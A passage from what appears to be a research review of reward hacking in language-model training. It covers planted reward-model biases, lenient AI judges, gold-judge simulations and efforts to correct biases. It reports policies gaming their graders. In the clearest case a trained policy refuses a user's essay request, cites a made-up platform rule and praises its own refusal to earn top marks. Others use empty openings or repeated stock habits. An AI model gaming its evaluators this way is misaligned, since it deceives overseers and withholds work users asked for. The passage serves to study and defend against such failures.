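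These flaws are more realistic than a bonus for saying "empower" because each comes from an omission a developer might plausibly make. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found real errors in unaltered AI judges, which gave credit for criteria that an answer only partly met, implied or loosely touched on. These errors depend on each rubric's wording, so a policy can't exploit them by adding one phrase to every answer. It might therefore take longer to find them than CHERRL's onsets suggest, and a detector that looks for a recurring phrase might miss them.

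The difference also affects which remedies might work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some of the rubric's criteria at random during training, which limits how much a policy can gain from any one of them. This could help against a criterion that the judge applies too generously, but it would not remove CHERRL's bonus, which is added outside the rubric. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing their flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten rescued most of the runs that had levelled off early, while the runs that had collapsed needed it on one step in two. In most cases the policy kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers.

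Wang and colleagues ran each setting in their main experiments once, with a single small policy. The training runs in their paper took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. They planted only one bias at a time, so their experiments don't show how several would interact. Repeating each setting with different random seeds would show how much of the spread in onsets is due to chance. Planting a feature at several starting frequencies, as Lyu and colleagues did, would separate the effect of its rarity from that of its association with good answers.

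## Misleading features planted in preference data

CHERRL's bonus was added directly to the training score, whereas an error in preference data has to be learned by a reward model before it can affect the policy. A reward model or policy can also end up favouring a feature that no rater liked, so it is risky to infer raters' preferences from a policy's behaviour.

### How few misleading labels are enough

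In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues planted a preference for bold text and another for lists. They started with 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers scored by GPT-4, and removed the examples that contained either format. They then added pairs consisting of a formatted answer and the same answer without the formatting, and labelled the formatted version the winner.

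They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs per format. The two responses in each pair again differed only in formatting, so an unbiased reward model would choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the original data | Chooses bold | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
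| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Of the 71,600 pairs, 0.14 per cent is about 100 and 0.7 per cent is about 500. Each test result is a percentage of 200 pairs, so it has a margin of error of about seven points. The first increase for bold could therefore be due to chance, but the jump for lists is too large to be.

So few pairs were probably enough because the researchers had first removed the formatted examples. This left the planted pairs as almost the only evidence about formatting in the reward model's training data, and the two answers in each pair differed only in formatting. In ordinary data, formatted answers sometimes lose, which would weaken the effect of the planted labels.

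### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues first tried best-of-n sampling with a reward model that had learned both biases. Llama-3-8B-it, which wrote the answers, already used a lot of formatting. As n grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent.

Training had a larger effect. The researchers took a model that rarely used bold and trained it in three ways. In the first, the biased reward model labelled one large batch of answers, and the policy learned from those comparisons by direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the second, they split the prompts into three batches, and the policy wrote fresh answers before each round. The third was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. The last column gives the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval,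 a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2 |
| DPO, one batch | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8 |

The two DPO runs had different results because only one used fresh answers. A policy that has learned to use some bold text writes more of it in the next round, which gives the reward model more bold answers to score highly.

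The figures do not show how much of the rise came from the planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues list two models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, using reward models trained without planted pairs. One used bold in 41.5 per cent of its answers, more than any of the deliberately biased runs, and the other used lists in 57.4 per cent. A separate DPO experiment with Llama-3-8B-it is a better comparison. In that experiment, even the reward model trained without planted pairs increased the use of both bold and lists. Planted bold pairs increased bold further, so the planted labels did affect the policy, but by adding to an existing tendency.

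### Searching for an unknown bias

Zhang and colleagues knew which formats to test for, but a developer with an unfamiliar reward model doesn't. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) therefore built an automatic search. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that the reward model may favour. Other models then rewrite answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward model's score on average but makes the answer worse according to an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The search keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and tests again.

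To find out what the search might miss, the researchers planted three biases, which favoured section headings, lists, and openings such as "Sure" or "Certainly". They planted these in the scores rather than in the data. Whenever the feature appeared, they raised the score from one copy of a reward model by a fixed amount and lowered the score from another copy by the same amount. They also added random noise to stand in for everything else that affects a score. They then checked how often the first step of the search, which proposes candidates, named the planted feature.

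The researchers present this recall rate only in graphs, and each point is based on only ten trials. Five successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24 to 76 per cent. Recall was highest when many answers had the feature and many lacked it. A search that learns from samples, like a policy that learns by trial and error, has trouble with features that rarely appear.

The search could also name the right feature when noise almost hid the bias. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy take this as a sign that the language model was not relying strictly on differences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The model may have been guessing. Lists and stock openings are well-known biases, so success with them is weak evidence that the search can find unfamiliar ones.

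The search found some unfamiliar biases in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model with public weights. Of 17 candidates that reached the final test, ten met the standard for both the reward model and the judge. One was a preference for triple spaces between words. The search arrived at it from a typing error in a single sampled answer. Spelling mistakes lowered the score, but a later variation, adding extra spaces, raised it.

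The researchers also wrote and tested a related feature, inspired by one of the search's findings. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding plausible false details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred the version with those details only 16 per cent of the time.

Some preferences depended on the topic. Adding a list made almost no difference to the score on a broad mixture of prompts but raised it by 2.3 points when users asked for a how-to guide. A developer who tested only the broad mixture would miss this effect.

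Some of these biases may never reach a policy because they favour text very unlike what a language model normally writes, as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy point out.

### A keyword the judge disliked

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) prepared a policy that tended to use the word "AI" in its good answers and leave it out of its poor ones. They planted nothing in the rater, GPT-4.1, which ranked four of the policy's answers to each of 5,120 prompts by quality. They then trained a reward model on the best and worst of the four answers to each prompt.

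When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers with similar content, it chose the version without the word 79.4 per cent of the time. Yet the labels it produced for the training data strongly favoured answers with the word, because the word appeared more often in better answers. In 41.21 per cent of the training pairs, only the winning answer contained the word, and in 0.12 per cent only the losing answer did.

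The reward model trained on these labels learned to reward the word itself. In a similar test with matched pairs, it scored the version with the word higher 76.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained the policy on these preferences, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19.4 to 100 per cent with both PPO and DPO. With best-of-16 sampling, it rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

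Hahm and colleagues repeated the labelling with 20 people to check that the pattern was not specific to GPT-4.1. Each person picked the best and worst of four answers to each of 50 prompts. The word appeared only in the best answer in 36.05 per cent of the 993 usable cases, and only in the worst answer in 1.31 per cent. Human labels would therefore contain the same misleading pattern. The researchers gave the matched pairs only to the AI judge, so these results do not show that the participants were indifferent to the word.

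The researchers then weakened the link between the word and quality:

| Link between word and quality | Only the winner has the word | Only the loser has the word | Share with the word, one answer | Share with the word, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41.21% | 0.12% | 20% | 60% |
| Weak | 22.56% | 0.66% | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Negligible | 5.74% | 9.21% | – | No rise |

When answers with and without the word were about equally good, those with the word lost slightly more often than they won, as expected from a judge that mildly disliked it. In that case, best-of-n sampling did not make the word more common. A small difference in quality was enough to triple its frequency, because a comparison records which answer won but not why or by how much.

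### Why a biased policy does not prove a biased rater

The word could have spread because the reward model had learned to score the word itself highly, or because it scored good answers highly and those answers happened to contain the word. Hahm and colleagues separated these explanations with two further experiments.

In the first, they replaced their reward model with four public ones that had never seen the misleading labels. In matched pairs, all four usually scored the version without the word higher. But when they selected from n of the policy's own answers, the word still became more common as n grew. One of them, a Skywork model, gave matched answers an average of 3.2 points with the word and 7.7 without it. For the policy's own answers, the averages were −6.3 with the word and −37.4 without it. The model's penalty for the word was far too small to outweigh the difference in quality.

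The second experiment used the same misleading labels to train two ordinary models, in which the word had no special link to quality. The share of answers containing the word still rose, from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one model and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other. The reward model's error therefore had an effect even without the prepared policy. This effect was much smaller than the rise to 100 per cent in the prepared policy, though the models differ too much for an exact comparison.

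Arithmetic shows how far a link with quality can go by itself. In the main experiment, the policy linked the word to quality mainly on certain prompts. In another version the link held on all prompts, and 45.4 per cent of single answers contained the word. Suppose an answer with the word always beats one without it. The selected answer then lacks the word only if all n answers lack it, so the share with the word is

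$$1 - (1 - 0.454)^n$$

| Answers drawn | Share if the word always wins | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 70.2% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| 16 | Over 99.9% | 97.2% |

The observed figures are close to this limit. A reward model that scored answers only on quality could produce much the same result if the better answers were nearly always the ones with the word.

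The raters were already judging correctly, but a developer who saw only the trained policy, with "AI" in every answer, might conclude that they liked the word. Retraining the raters would not help. The remedy is to break the link between the word and quality in the policy's own answers, for example by collecting good answers without the word.

Comparing pairs of answers that differ only in the feature can show why it is favoured. If raters prefer the version with the feature, they have the bias. If only the reward model scores that version higher, it has learned the wrong pattern from sound judgements. If neither favours it, the feature is probably correlated with quality. The method is imperfect because adding a word to create a pair can make a sentence clumsy, and the rater or reward model may be responding to that instead.

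The experiment also makes exploitation harder to measure. As the word became more common, the policy's answers won more comparisons against the original policy's, which suggests that their quality was improving too. Counting the word would reveal a side effect of training, but the score was not rising at the expense of quality.

Hahm and colleagues built the link deliberately and say it is an open question whether such links arise in normal training. When they mixed pairs in which only the winner had the word into an ordinary preference dataset, a 5 per cent share was enough to produce an effect about as strong as the original. They also repeated the best-of-n experiment with nine less innocuous features, including promotion of particular brands, political propaganda and statements in favour of the AI's own survival, and all nine became more common.

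### Removing a known bias

Developers who know about a bias can try to correct the reward model. Zhang and colleagues first deleted every pair in which either answer contained bold text or a list. This almost eliminated the bias, but it also removed 57 per cent of the data, and accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4 to 64.4 per cent. They then trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and kept only the quality score. Its preference for bold fell from 89.0 to 50.5 per cent and its preference for lists from 92.5 to 53.0 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the same comparisons.

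By those measures, the second method succeeded. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such tests cannot establish success because they examine the reward model on a fixed set of answers. A policy trained against the corrected reward model writes different answers and may shift to another feature that the reward model also overvalues.

Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model and planted a bias against long responses. They subtracted up to eight points from the reward for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and ran each penalty strength with four random seeds.

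| Measure | No penalty | With the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less factually accurate. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

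The results do not fully establish the mechanism. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words, and that reward models favour the resulting confidence. But confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15. Some of the lost accuracy may come directly from shorter answers, which would suggest that the penalty was too strong, not that the policy had learned a new way to exploit the reward model. Repeating the experiment with a planted preference for confidence, at several strengths, would distinguish the two explanations.

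A small calculation shows why the same correction can help one policy and harm another. Suppose a reward model gives one unwarranted point for each unit of length and one for each unit of confidence. In the original policy's answers, both features follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and $c$ is the correlation between them. With $\beta = 1$, optimal training moves the averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = g_L + c\,g_C \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = g_C + c\,g_L$$

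where $g_L$ and $g_C$ are the points per unit of length and confidence. The correction sets $g_L$ to zero and leaves $g_C$ at 1.

| Longer answers are | Length, before correction | Length, after | Confidence, before correction | Confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident ($c = 0.5$) | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Less confident ($c = -0.5$) | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | **+1.0** |

In the first row, the correction reduces both distortions. In the second, the credit for length had limited the shift towards confidence, because longer answers hedged more. Removing that credit doubles the shift. The reward model and the correction are the same in both rows, so testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers would give the same result for both.

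Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies for which every score on the fixed answers is identical, even if the evaluator knows each answer's true quality. Training then succeeds cleanly with one policy, succeeds with side effects with another, shifts to a different bias with the third, and overcorrects with the fourth. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to examine answers from policies optimised before and after the correction, and measure other suspect features as well as the one being corrected.

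They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported all of this evidence. Twelve reported that a policy's answers improved but didn't measure enough of the other features. The success of those corrections is therefore unproven, though they may have worked.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences for length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five strong reward models, and proposed editing out simple biases after training. When the same group later retested this edit using best-of-n sampling, it still improved results with four of the five reward models. Another published method they retested reduced the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of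 them this preference was stronger than the original bias. Best-of-n sampling selects among answers to the same prompt, so the overall correlation was the wrong measure to check.

Correcting several biases together might leave the policy fewer alternatives. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a method that identifies which superficial features most influence a reward model on a given dataset, then reduces their influence. The method's main version raised scores on three reward-model benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on average. These gains are large, but if Lamparth and colleagues are right, they cannot show what a policy would do after training against the edited model.

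### Retraining the reward model on its failures

A developer can also wait for the policy to exploit the reward model, then label the results and retrain the reward model on them. Hahm and colleagues did this for five rounds. The keyword spread much as before in the second and third rounds, but its growth had slowed considerably by the fifth because most new answers by then contained the word. The share of pairs in which both answers had it rose from 3 to 65 per cent, and such pairs cannot train a reward model to favour the word. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, so the method did not separate the word from what made the answers good.

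Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried retraining on a wider range of exploits, none of which they had planted. A 35-billion-parameter policy learned to write counselling replies that scored highly on a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. Its reward score kept rising, but its result on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. In a parallel experiment on short stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

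The researchers had compiled a list of such habits by having another language model read the policy's outputs during training. For the retraining experiment, they used the list to build about 15,000 new pairs of counselling replies, each containing a high-scoring reply with none of the habits and a reply with at least one. They added these pairs to roughly 30,000 original examples and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.61 per cent, compared with 78.48 per cent for the old one.

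As before, a policy trained against the new reward model scored higher over time, while its benchmark result improved and then declined. Its habits were mostly different from the earlier ones. This fits the argument that pressure moves to other features, but the evidence comes from one task and one run, and two runs against the same reward model might also produce somewhat different habits. The researchers' method of choosing the winning replies may have contributed too. These replies had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new one could have inherited any of its preferences that were not on the list.

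Baldo and colleagues had more success leaving the reward model unchanged and updating a set of penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model checked a sample of the policy's outputs for new habits. It could add one penalty at a time, and a judge then subtracted half a point for each listed habit that a reply showed. Late in training, the MindEval score averaged 3.84, compared with 3.39 for the reward model alone. The model that proposed the penalties also scored the benchmark, which could have favoured this method, but scores from a different model, Kimi-K3, showed a similar gap. Because a penalty can be added only after a habit has appeared, "Okay" spread just as quickly under this method until a penalty covered it.

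## AI judges whose biases were already documented

Baldo and colleagues could identify their counselling policy's habits only after training had produced them. With some AI judges, researchers know which habits to expect because they have already measured the judge's biases on a fixed set of answers. Training a policy against such a judge is a natural experiment. Nobody planted the bias, but researchers know its direction and can check whether the policy moves towards it. They also need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

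### How researchers measure a judge's biases

The simplest test is for position bias, a preference for an answer because it comes first or last. Researchers show the judge the same two answers in both orders. Suppose it picks answer A 62 per cent of the time when A comes first and 50 per cent when A comes second. The 12-point difference is position bias, and the average, 56 per cent, is the judge's preference without the effect of order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this bias can reach 10 to 15 percentage points. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), it is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, as one policy's answers to the same prompt often are.

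Researchers test for length bias with matched pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did for formatting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that judges tend to prefer the longer version even if the extra text is irrelevant or repetitive.

To test for surface cues, researchers can remove the substance of an answer and leave only the cue. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response with no content, such as a colon or the words "Thought process:", and asked whether the response was right. On one set of general questions, Llama-3-70B accepted "Thought process:" 73 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 29 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5 per cent. These models are now old, but the spread shows that a bias measured in one judge may be much stronger or weaker in another.

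Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a gold judgement of the same answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses questions that the judge got wrong and tests whether it favours its own wrong answer more than a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

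*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared where medical judges ranked their own answers with where outside judges ranked the same answers. On one set of questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to something in the text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines the same bias in judges that score answers from related models but never their own.

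Some of these measurements are imprecise. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) points out that EvalBiasBench, a public test set, has only 80 hand-written examples covering six types of bias. That is about 13 per type. A judge that failed three of 13 could have a true failure rate between about 5 and 54 per cent.

### Which biases a policy can exploit

A judge can have a large bias that the policy can't exploit. For example, a judge may favour the answer it sees first, but the training program decides the order, so a policy can't gain this advantage by writing differently. Developers can also cancel this position bias with few comparisons. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the developers arranged them in a ring and had the judge compare neighbours, so each answer came first once and second once. This took 16 comparisons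 instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

It is less clear whether a policy can exploit a judge's self-preference. Under GRPO, a flat bonus for all of a policy's answers would cancel out. But if the judge favours text that resembles its own, a policy from another model family could get higher rewards by imitating that style. Length and stock phrases are entirely under the policy's control, so biases towards them are the easiest to exploit.

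If a judge tends to accept vague or partial answers, a policy can also exploit this leniency by mentioning many points without addressing any of them properly.

### A lenient judge before and after training

Mahmoud and colleagues came close to a full natural experiment on leniency. They first had several judges check Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts against rubrics, and compared each verdict with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. From the results they chose a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights.

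They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each judge in each subject, with all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three frontier models rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance in the rubric.

| Judge and subject | Wrong approvals before training (share of all verdicts) | Wrong rejections before training | New credits that the panel rejected during training |
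|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge was already lenient before training, and the policy moved towards that leniency. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise in medicine. The figures are conservative, because an answer that fooled even one of the three frontier models did not count.

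Part of the rise could have happened without errors becoming more frequent. Once a policy stops making real progress, it earns few legitimate new credits, so errors make up a larger share of the new credits it receives. The rising percentage therefore does not prove that exploitation was speeding up. HealthBench scores do show, however, that the medical policy trained with the weak judge was getting worse. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and it had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The medical policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

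Partly met, implied and loosely matched criteria each accounted for roughly a third of the 53,447 wrong credits. These shares hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges, but the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. Before training, it made only two to four times as many wrong approvals. The two measures use different voting rules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a test on ordinary answers underestimates how many wrong credits a lenient judge will give in training.

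The strong judge did not correct for flaws in the rubrics. Using the rubrics, the three frontier models preferred the trained medical policy to the original model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and under 9 per cent to errors and other things it should avoid, so even a perfect judge applying them would have rewarded the same long answers.

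### A second judge whose scores fall

*Rubric Dropout* reports more training runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, whose leniency Mahmoud and colleagues had already documented. The policy was Qwen3-8B, and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every 20 training steps, both judges scored the policy's answers to questions from benchmarks outside its training data.

In medicine, the score given by GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72 per cent, while the score given by Claude peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined. In science, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak by step 600. GPT-4o-mini rejected at most 3.1 per cent of the criteria that Claude accepted, so nearly all of the disagreement came from GPT-4o-mini approving criteria that Claude rejected. Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and the policy filled them with repeated headers and placeholder lists.

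The researchers argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge could not produce this divergence, because it would shift the whole curve by the same amount. That is true of a bias that affects all answers equally, but not of a fixed dislike of some feature. If Claude marked down headers regardless of content, the scores it gave would fall as headers became more common, even if the answers were no worse. The researchers concede that their test cannot rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy, so they also examined the answers themselves.

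The remedy, leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, helped more in science than in medicine. With about half the criteria left out, the average Claude score late in training was 57.4 per cent in science, compared with 50.4 without the remedy, and 30.1 per cent in medicine, compared with 28.2. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak.

### When training finds the bias first

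Zhao and colleagues discovered the bias during training rather than before it. They were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge when the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy was writing only openings such as "Solution", and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then tested how often various judges accept empty responses.

The run leaves little doubt that a policy can find this weakness. But the researchers chose what to measure based on what had already happened, so the result doesn't count as a successful prediction. Lyu and colleagues later trained policies against judges with known weaknesses of this kind, though they also planted the behaviour in the policy.

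Once researchers know about such a weakness, they can often remove it through training. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to a judge's training data. The new judges accepted almost none of the empty responses, including ones absent from the training data, and agreed with human verdicts as closely as before.

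### Gold-judge simulations

In a gold-judge simulation, researchers train smaller judges to imitate a gold judge, train policies against the imitators, and score the results with the gold judge. The bias is whatever the imitators get wrong. The researchers do not choose it, but they can measure it on any answer at any point in training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using learned reward models. They found that the gold score rises and then falls, while the imitator's score keeps rising. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point did not measurably improve the gold score.

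*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with language models as judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which was also the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores.

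Some of the imitators learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, by copying the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. These reasoning judges then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward for coming close to the gold score $s$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the imitator's score and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A score three points off still gets 0.89, and an unusable one gets −1.

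The researchers trained three small policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores collapsed. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Penalties for drifting from the original policy, tested at four strengths, did not prevent it either.

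Simple inaccuracy in the imitators cannot explain the fall. Suppose an imitator's errors follow a bell curve, have nothing to do with an answer's quality, and spread half as widely as the gold scores. On the agreement measure that Liu and colleagues used, Krippendorff's alpha, this imitator would reach about 0.89, close to the 0.88 of their largest non-reasoning judge. Each extra point from the imitator would then bring an average gain of

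$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5^2} = 0.8$$

gold points, and the gold score would keep rising. It fell, so the errors on the policy's later answers must have been larger or more one-sided than those on the test answers. The researchers had trained and tested the imitators on answers from other models, not from the policies they would later score.

### How a policy fooled the gold judge

Before Liu and colleagues read the trained policies' answers, the reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem. Policies trained against them earned rising scores from the gold judge as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

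In one example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama policy refuses, saying that the platform's rules forbid it to write text. It then writes an end-of-response marker, a comment that the refusal was correct, and a made-up rule against writing 350-word essays. The gold judge treats the made-up rule as real and gives the refusal 9 out of 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 of the policy's answers, and all of them used the same strategy.

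Wang and colleagues had to add a bonus before self-praise raised the score, but in this experiment it raised the score without one, and the policy learned to use it. The gold judge's instructions already told it to give very low marks to answers crafted to win a high score. The researchers tried several stronger warnings, some aimed specifically at this trick, but the judge still missed it.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of another model. In creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and behind only OpenAI's o3. It scored 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's harder questions. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 per cent in creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the harder questions. It had learned to extend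 the user's request with requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own.

The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are OpenAI models, so a judge from another company would have been a harder test of how widely the trick works.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict which imitators would lead to high gold scores:

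| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Policy's final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 0.897 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, not copied from the gold judge | 0.851 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, not copied from the gold judge | 0.860 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.859 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.893 | High |

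Gupta and Joshi cite a similar mismatch, in which a checklist judge did worse than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential, but the table also fits a less welcome explanation. An imitator that copies the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, so that whatever fools the imitator fools the gold judge too. Errors that both judges share don't show up in the gap between their scores. A widening gap is therefore a warning sign, but a small one may only mean that the policy has fooled both judges. The policies that refused to do their job had the best gold scores in the study.

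Using several gold judges helps to the extent that their weaknesses differ. If three judges each accept 10 per cent of bad answers, all three will accept one bad answer in 1,000 when their errors are independent, but one in ten when they share the same weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues drew their panel from three companies for this reason and checked it against human experts, but shared errors remain possible.

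They also tried a check that uses no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference should shrink if the policy is learning what the rubric asks for. Within each of their four runs, the measure correlated at 0.91 or higher with the panel's scores. With the weak judge, the measure and the panel's scores stopped improving at about the same point partway through training, while the judge's own scores kept rising. The researchers haven't tested the measure on a policy like Liu and colleagues', which fooled the evaluator itself.

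### What measuring a bias in advance cannot settle

A natural experiment gives researchers no control over the size of the bias. Wang and colleagues could raise their planted bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 and keep everything else the same. To change the bias, Mahmoud and colleagues had to replace one judge with another, and GPT-4o-mini differs from gpt-oss-120b in many ways besides leniency. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once, so some of the difference between runs could be due to chance.

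Researchers cannot easily separate one bias from another. The policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained wrote much longer answers as training went on. This may have happened because the rubrics required so much content, because the judge accepted loose coverage, or because the judge favored long answers.

The training method could also be responsible for longer answers. According to *RL in Name Only?* (2025), GRPO can lengthen answers by itself, because it spreads each answer's reward or penalty evenly over its tokens. A penalty of 1 is 0.01 per token in a 100-token answer but only 0.002 in a 500-token one, so training discourages long bad answers less strongly than short ones. Comparing two judges under the same training method partly controls for this effect, but a single run does not.

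The traits that judges reward or penalize can also be correlated in the answers themselves. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. Training a policy with a judge that penalizes flattery could therefore make its answers longer, even if the judge has no length bias.

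Researchers can regain some control by removing a measured bias in steps. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the reward came from a frozen critic, a network that gives each answer a single number. It scored short answers higher than their correctness justified. The researchers estimated this bias and trained four policies, each with a different share of it removed. With no correction, answers became 35 per cent shorter. With the two intermediate corrections, one policy's answers became 4 per cent shorter and the other's 13 per cent longer. With the full correction, answers became 34 per cent longer.

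The runs differed only in the strength of the correction, so the steady change in length is good evidence that the policy was responding to the length bias left in the reward. The full correction overshot, although it should have removed the bias. The estimate of the bias may have fitted the original answers better than those the policy later wrote. The critic was not a language-model judge, but the same procedure would work with one. An experimenter could measure how the judge's scores change with length, then subtract a quarter, a half and all of that effect in separate runs.

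## Teaching a model fictional reward-model biases

In the experiments described so far, a policy could exploit an error only after finding it by chance. A language model can also learn about its grader from text, so researchers can give it a false belief about the grader and test whether it acts on that belief.

### How invented documents implant a belief

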